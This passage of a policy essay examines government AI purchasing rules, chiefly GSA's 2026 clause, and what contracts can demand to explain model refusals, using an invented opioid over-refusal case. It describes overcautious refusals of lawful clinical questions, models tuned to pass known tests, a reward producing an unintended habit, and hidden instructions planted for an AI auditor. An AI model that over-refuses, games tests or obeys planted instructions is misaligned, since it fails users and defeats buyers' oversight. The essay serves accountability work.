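GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally changing them. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described formal rulemaking as a future step on 27 November. Until that rulemaking happens, the clause remains GSA policy unless the agency withdraws it.

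The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor's duty still covers training, but because it requires only reasonable efforts, the contractor can meet it without explaining which data produced the model's behaviour.

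The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This is the most useful right in the clause for studying dispositions, because an agency can measure a model's refusal rate or political lean directly. It can also repeat the tests after an update to see whether a disposition has changed, but finding out why would still require the developer's records.

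Contractors must themselves tell the government within seven days about a material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable. This rule would cover a model that begins to comply with harmful requests, but it would cover one that becomes overcautious only if the contractor accepted that the extra refusals made its performance worse. The March draft required the notice to describe the change, its purpose and how the supplier had evaluated it, but not the training data behind it.

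The final clause also distinguishes degrees of openness. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a fully open model has public architecture and weights, public code for training and data processing, and public datasets for training, validation and testing. Olmo 3 would probably qualify, but open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen would not.

This distinction matches what an investigator needs, but GSA uses it to decide when contractors must pass the clause's rules on foreign ownership and control down to suppliers. Contractors don't have to do so for the makers of fully open models or other open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. Publishing training data therefore makes a model somewhat easier to sell to the government, though developers who keep their data secret can still sell theirs.

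### Who has to answer

According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), most government contractors use AI models or build them into other products rather than training their own. They can't guarantee that a model is neutral, and they often can't get details of how it was configured. The June draft of the clause gave them 30 days to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, information that developers don't usually share with customers.

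The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, calls this a problem of "flow ups". A main contractor can usually impose terms on a subcontractor it has hired for a job, but it has much less power over the developer of a popular model, who may have no part in the government contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models couldn't meet the terms and would be shut out.

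GSA accepted much of this argument. Under the final clause, contractors pass its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had proposed this rule over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

A clause that binds only companies handling government data is sensible for protecting that data, but it works badly for tracing a disposition. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data, so the clause doesn't bind the developer, even though only the developer knows what the model was trained on. The main contractor is still responsible for the clause, but it can't pass on information it doesn't have.

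The Business Software Alliance says that fine-tuning, distillation and relabelling often leave no trace in a model's standard documentation, which creates what it calls a "hidden lineage". The group uses this to argue against rules on foreign components, but the missing records would also make it harder for an agency to look for inherited traits. They are strong evidence that resellers can't reconstruct a model's history, but weaker evidence that developers can't, because a developer can record each teacher model when it uses one.

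### Trade secrets and unclear standards

Suppliers also object to revealing how their products work. The Business Software Alliance warned that the June draft's requirements for logs and summaries of a system's intermediate steps could expose proprietary reasoning and routing logic. It wanted records good enough to investigate the government's own use of a system, without a general duty to explain the model. Such records would answer many questions about refusals. For example, an agency could learn from a log entry whether a filter blocked a request, without seeing the filter's design.

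The neutrality terms drew a different complaint from the Association for Competitive Technology, which argued that the June draft would put virtually every model in violation because all developers choose their training data intentionally. This reads too much into the draft, which banned the intentional embedding of partisan judgments, not data selection as such. But the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A developer who removes low-quality websites may unintentionally shift the political balance of the data, and an outsider would see the same missing sites whether or not the shift was intended.

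The association had a stronger argument when it said that contractors can't audit the training decisions behind an open-weight model. The June draft would have made a small company that adapted such a model responsible for training decisions it could not inspect.

The association also objected that the government didn't have to reveal its test methods until it was terminating a contract. Secrecy is useful here because suppliers could train a model to pass a known test. The association accepted this and asked only for a fixed, general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract.

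The final clause answers some of these complaints. It removes most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction to this change by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, but the clause no longer lists them, so a contractor would have to look for them in the executive order.

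The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is no clearer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that people could interpret it very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the new wording on accuracy gave officials some room to coerce suppliers, though less than earlier drafts had. Without a published definition, two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about its politics.

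### Suppliers who mark their own work

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thinks the government asks for too little. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the budget office's memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. Suppliers choose the benchmarks, run the tests and report the scores, and they can tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark. They also receive the reports of biased answers and decide whether to act on them.

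GSA's clause partly meets this objection by reserving the government's right to run its own tests. But the clause doesn't require those tests, so an agency without the staff or interest to run them would still depend on the supplier's results.

Hickok also complains that the memorandum does not ask for data sources or set a minimum level of detail for the cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, describes the training data only as public information, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. An agency could accept that card as meeting the memorandum's minimum requirements and learn almost nothing about where the model's refusals come from.

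Hickok is right about the gap but expects too much from filling it. The article argues that a model trained mostly on politically polarised sources will give similarly polarised answers. However, the retraining experiments on Olmo 3 suggest a much looser connection between a model's sources and its answers, at least in fine-tuning.

The rules may take a while to apply to many important contracts. The largest developers already had agreements with the government when the memorandum appeared, and agencies have to amend those agreements only where practicable. Hickok gives the example of xAI, which signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency.

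### European terms that start from the data

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI give training data a much larger role. A network of public buyers backed by the European Commission developed them, and an updated version appeared in March 2025 to reflect the AI Act. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses. The full version covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, and a lighter version covers other systems.

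In the full version, the supplier promises to follow data governance practices that cover how it collected its data, where they came from, how it labelled and cleaned them, and whether they contain harmful biases. The supplier also hands over technical documentation, and the buyer can have the supplier's compliance audited. A buyer could therefore learn things that the Act's public summary of training content leaves out, such as how people labelled the examples.

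These terms only partly address the questions that concern US agencies. They mainly target biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination, so they might not cover a mild political lean. An ordinary chatbot for drafting letters would usually fall under the lighter version of the terms. A European reseller of an American model has no more power over the model's developer than a US contractor does, so it may sign a promise about data it has never seen.

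Germany's MÖVE scores avoid that problem by using only what developers have already published, but they can't fill the gaps in it.

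## What a purchase contract could realistically require

A reseller can't disclose training data it has never seen, and a developer that has the data may still not know which part made its model refuse a request. A realistic contract term requires information that exists and that the buyer can check in some way.

Few contracts currently require much of suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate makes up 77% of the provisions, and only 5.3% concern transparency. The paper proposes standard clauses and a fact sheet that every supplier would have to complete before winning or renewing a contract.

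The table lists six possible demands, ordered from easiest to hardest to meet. Its judgments are inferences from the experiments on open models, OpenAI's investigation of goblins, and existing contract terms.

| Demand | Who has the information | Can the developer produce it after training? | How a buyer could check it | Main cost or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of data sources, teacher models and graders at each stage | Developer | Mostly, if it kept records | Signed statements, membership tests | Reveals part of the training recipe |
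| Refusal policy, with the datasets that teach it | Developer | The policy, yes; the datasets, if it labelled them | Behavioural tests, a sample of the data | Helps people who want to get round refusals |
| Notice when either changes | Developer, and any reseller that adds prompts or filters | Only from its logs | Repeating the same tests | Paperwork |
| Results of removal or retraining experiments | Developer | Yes, with saved checkpoints, data and code | An auditor repeats one | Computing time, unflattering results |
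| Attribution by an independent auditor | Developer has the data; auditor produces the scores | Yes, with the same materials | Retraining | $1 million or more, risk of leaks |
| Certified origin of a named value | Nobody | No | No known method | A promise the supplier can't keep |

### Testing the refusals first

Suppose a federal health agency buys a chat assistant from a reseller. The agency's hospital pharmacists find that the assistant often declines to discuss maximum doses of opioid painkillers, a lawful and routine subject for them. The agency writes 100 questions about these doses and 100 similar ones about other medicines. It asks each question ten times, then repeats the test with one setting changed at a time.

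| Setting (invented example) | Opioid questions refused | Other questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 62% | 3% |
| Without the agency's system prompt | 61% | 3% |
| Without the reseller's filter | 57% | 3% |
| With a line stating that users are hospital pharmacists | 9% | 2% |

The problem is specific to opioids, and the agency's own instructions don't explain it. With 100 questions, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of up to about 10 points either way, so the small drop without the filter may be due to chance. The added line seems to fix the problem, but before adopting it, the agency should check that the assistant still declines requests it should decline, such as a request for help poisoning someone.

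The test takes 8,000 responses and some staff time, and requires no information about training. According to Will, GSA's clause gives the government the right to run its own tests, including on "other factors determined by the Government", so it already allows this one. The agency would need the reseller's help only to switch off the filter.

So the agency can probably get its pharmacists the answers they need without learning anything about the training data. But it still won't know whether the developer intended the refusals, whether they will return in the next version, or which other subjects have the same problem.

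### An inventory of sources, teachers and graders

Ai2 publishes most of this information for Olmo 3, so a developer with good records can produce it. Without them, a developer may be unable to tell which version of a teacher model wrote which responses. A sensible contract would ask for whatever records exist for current models and require full records for models trained later.

A reseller would have to get the inventory from the developer. GSA's clause could help because, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must show compliance by providing signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks. But this requirement doesn't cover a developer that never handles government data, so the agency would need a separate term requiring the reseller to obtain the inventory before bidding.

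The contract could also make the inventory easier to verify by giving an auditor access to token probabilities, which membership tests need, and to the model as it was before fine-tuning, which the fine-tuning tests in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) also need. The tests would help confirm a listed dataset, but they would rarely reveal one missing from the inventory.

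If the inventory names a public model as the teacher that wrote the assistant's safety responses, the agency can put its opioid questions to that model. If the teacher refuses 70% of them and other models refuse very few, the teacher is a good candidate for the source of the assistant's refusals, although the teacher and the assistant could both have learned the habit from similar web pages. This is another behavioural test, but without the inventory the agency wouldn't have known which model to try.

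Developers have commercial reasons to resist disclosing their training sources. Competitors would like to know the proportions of the data mix, and the owner of a teacher model might object to its use. The agency's test needs only the teacher's name and version, so the contract could let developers withhold the exact proportions.

### The refusal policy and the data that teach it

Developers often write down when a model should refuse, if only in instructions to raters and graders, and they can hand over those documents after training. They will find it harder to identify which datasets the model learned each rule from unless someone labelled the data by subject.

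A policy is evidence of what the developer wanted, but the model may have learned something else. For example, the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins came from a reward meant to encourage something else. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly notes that if a company restricts auditors' access, their conclusions may cover only a policy's intent, not its effectiveness.

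But the agency's options depend on whether the refusals are intentional. If the policy allows answers to clinicians, the opioid refusals are a defect, and the agency can demand a repair before anyone knows the cause. If the policy requires the refusals, the agency must negotiate an exception or buy another model. The policy is therefore probably the most useful of the six disclosures for its cost, though nobody has measured this.

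The datasets could suggest an explanation to test. If many of the training refusals concern overdoses and contain the words "maximum dose", the phrase may have become a cue for refusal, as harmless phrases did in the experiments on refusal triggers. The agency can ask for "the top of the usual range" instead and see whether the refusals stop.

A detailed policy would also help people find gaps in it, so a developer may reasonably insist that the agency read it in confidence. The datasets are even more sensitive. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a way to inspect private code without releasing it. An AI auditor runs inside secure hardware, answers yes-or-no questions and produces a signed transcript. The same method might answer a question such as "Does this dataset contain refusals to clinicians?", though this is an inference from its use on code. The developer could hide instructions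 to the AI auditor in the material, and although the transcript would record them, someone would have to read it to find them.

### Notice of changes

A developer can't reconstruct changes it never logged, so a contract has to require notice from the start. GSA's clause covers changes that make a model substantially worse, but not changes to training data or refusal policy as such.

The hard part is deciding which changes suppliers must report. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that the June draft of the clause covered any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. It argued that suppliers make hundreds or even thousands of changes a day, many of them automatic, and that contracting officers would learn little from the reports. It proposed requiring notice only of changes likely to have such an effect, judged by the system's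 importance and the degree of risk.

For refusals, a short list of events would avoid most of this problem. It could cover new model versions, further post-training, new teachers or graders, edits to the refusal policy, and changes to system prompts or filters, but would exclude routine server maintenance. This list is an inference from research on the causes of refusals.

Changes outside the model belong on the list because they can alter its behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift and proposes that audit conclusions should automatically lose their validity when an important assumption no longer holds. An agency could likewise treat its own test results as valid only for the version and settings it tested.

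In the opioid case, the agency should repeat its questions after every notice, and once a month in case the supplier fails to report a change. Suppose refusals rose from 5% in March to 62% in April, and the supplier's log for that period lists only a new model version. The agency then knows which update to ask about and can request the old version in the meantime. If the supplier also changed its filter that month, testing the new model with the old filter would help separate the effects of the two changes.

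### The supplier's own retraining experiments

Only the developer can run retraining experiments, but it can run them after the model is finished if it has kept the checkpoints, data and code. To investigate a refusal, it can often start by repeating only post-training, which costs roughly $440,000 for the larger Olmo 3 Think.

Experiments on small models cost much less. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining took 790 processor-hours for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for one with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. At $2 an hour, about the rate implied by Olmo 3's published costs, those runs would cost roughly $1,600 and $12,600. A large developer could easily afford to train such models with and without a suspect source. But the results might not hold for the model the agency bought, since the most influential examples of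 bad advice differed considerably from one model to another.

A contract could ask for existing results at almost no cost, but a developer that has run ten experiments might share only the most favorable one. An experiment run for the buyer is better evidence if both sides agree beforehand on the questions, the data to change, the number of runs and a comparison with random data. The agreement should cover replacing examples as well as deleting them, because Google DeepMind's researchers found that replacement revealed effects that deletion had hidden.

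| Change to the post-training data (invented example) | Opioid questions refused |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Delete 1,400 random safety examples | 61% |
| Delete all 1,400 refusals about opioids | 55% |
| Replace those refusals with helpful answers where the request is lawful | 11% |

A supplier that reported only the deletions could truthfully say that removing the opioid examples lowers the rate by just 7 points. Replacing the refusals in those examples with helpful answers lowers it by 51 points, so the responses matter much more than the deletions suggest. Some of that fall comes from adding helpful answers, though, so the table doesn't prove that the old refusals caused all of it.

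The replacement also produces the repaired model the agency wanted, but the agency could have asked for the repair directly. Judging from the refusal-trigger experiments, a few hundred lawful requests paired with helpful answers might be enough, and the developer wouldn't need to know how the refusals began. The full experiment is probably worth its cost only if the agency suspects deliberate bias or expects to meet the same problem in other models.

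### An auditor with confidential access

An independent auditor can examine data that a developer would not give to a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits of leading AI developers in their purchasing requirements, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They propose four levels of assurance and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

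| Level | Typical length | Access most useful for tracing a refusal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with filters on or off; company statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Parts of the training data, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All weights and training data | Several million dollars a year |
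| 4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit would show whether a filter is responsible for a refusal. Influence functions need both weights and training data, and auditors get full access to both only at level 3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 3 was not yet feasible but might be in early 2027 with heavy investment. A narrower arrangement may be possible sooner, in which the auditor runs attribution software on the developer's own computers, uses only post-training data, and takes away only scores and general descriptions. This is an inference from their proposal, which does not mention attribution of refusals.

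Methods from other industries could protect the developer's secrets during an audit. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", isolated environments where a separate team can study confidential files. An AI auditor could also work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices, under a confidentiality agreement with penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations on secure hardware that protects both sides' information, though only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

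Computing may be a small part of the total cost. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the computation needed for gradient methods grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents. On one processor, the time per 1,000 documents ranged from 0.54 hours for a version of TRAK to 7.7 hours for a job that included EK-FAC. At those speeds, scoring 90,000 safety examples, about the number in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data, would take between 49 and 693 hours. Larger models would take longer. The speed tests in *dattri-LLM* include a model with 110 billion weights, but they score only 512 training sequences.

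The expert labour is harder for an ordinary buyer to afford. The Federation of American Scientists looked at more than 600 state AI contracts and found a median value of about $1 million, so a level 2 audit could cost as much as the purchase itself. A central buyer such as GSA would be better placed to commission one audit for many agencies. States could do the same through the shared contracts they already use, although the Federation warns that sharing also locks many governments into the same bad terms.

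The contract must define the auditor's access precisely, as a recent dispute over access at OpenAI shows. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, was to send six evaluators for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. An agency can avoid a similar dispute by naming in the contract the models, training stages and datasets that its auditor may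 examine.

Audits arranged for other purposes probably won't help the pharmacists. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Brundage and colleagues likewise focus on serious harms such as cyberattacks and stolen models. Unnecessary refusals are minor by comparison, so the agency would have to add them to the auditor's instructions.

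Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, a fair question even though Desai's company sells AI assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the findings and, eventually, to come from someone other than the audited company. A government buyer could meet the second condition by hiring the auditor itself.

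Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a problem that is especially serious for attribution, because an auditor with every file could still produce a ranking that retraining would contradict. In the opioid case, the auditor might report that one teacher model wrote most of the highest-scoring refusals, and that a reward also favoured vague answers about drugs. Finding the reward would be valuable, but the agency should ask for a retraining test before it accepts either the teacher model or the reward as the cause.

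### A certified explanation

The agency might also ask the supplier to certify where the model's "excessive caution about opioids" came from. Even a developer with every relevant file may be unable to answer, because the effects of several sources and training stages may overlap, and a signed explanation would then be a guess with legal weight.

With good records, the supplier could certify that it used a particular dataset at a particular stage. It could also certify that replacing 1,400 responses lowered the refusal rate from 62% to 11%, averaged over five runs. Both statements are useful, but neither identifies a single origin for the model's caution.

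*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic way to prove claims about a trained model without revealing its weights or training data. The developer first commits to a fixed version of the model. The auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves how well that version predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, producing a proof for the operations covered took 131 seconds. This could stop a supplier from substituting a better-behaved model during a test. However, the proof doesn't show which training sources shaped the model's behavior, and Liang and colleagues consider a proof of the whole training process computationally impractical.

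A contract should not require certification of where a model's values came from. This is an inference from the failures of attribution so far, and better methods could change it.

### Behaviour, sources or full openness

The case for regulating only behaviour is strong when the complaint is an ordinary refusal. The agency found a likely remedy with 200 questions, while a list of training sources would have left its pharmacists waiting for one. Behavioural terms also apply equally to a large developer and to a small company that adapted someone else's model. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) asked GSA to rely on widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards. An agency could compromise by publishing some test questions and keeping the rest secret.

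The weakness of this position is that a test can detect only what someone thought to look for, and few buyers would have tested for goblins. A test also can't establish intent, which matters because the executive order bans deliberately encoded ideology.

Supporters of disclosure can fairly say that knowing the sources helps a buyer decide what to test. They can also note that some state contracts run for a decade or more, so a buyer that leaves disclosure out may wait years for another chance to require it. Their argument is weaker when they treat a list of sources as an explanation of the model's behavior. Brundage and colleagues add that public disclosure can't provide enough assurance about the most advanced models, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential. They therefore favor confidential audits rather than dropping the demand.

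The best argument for buying a fully open model is that outside researchers can obtain its training data and repeat the training. For this reason, nearly all the outside experiments that traced habits through real post-training data used models such as Olmo. A buyer of such a model could hire anyone to investigate it and publish the results, without negotiating access.

Requiring full openness would rule out the leading commercial models and open-weight models. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that even the June draft's requirements for open-weight developers could leave the government more dependent on a few large, closed models. A health agency might reasonably accept less information in return for a model that makes fewer medical mistakes. Openness also doesn't guarantee an explanation. Rosser and Lee had Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and still couldn't trace most of its habits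 to particular examples. But openness lets the buyer check whether a supplier has an explanation and whether it is correct.
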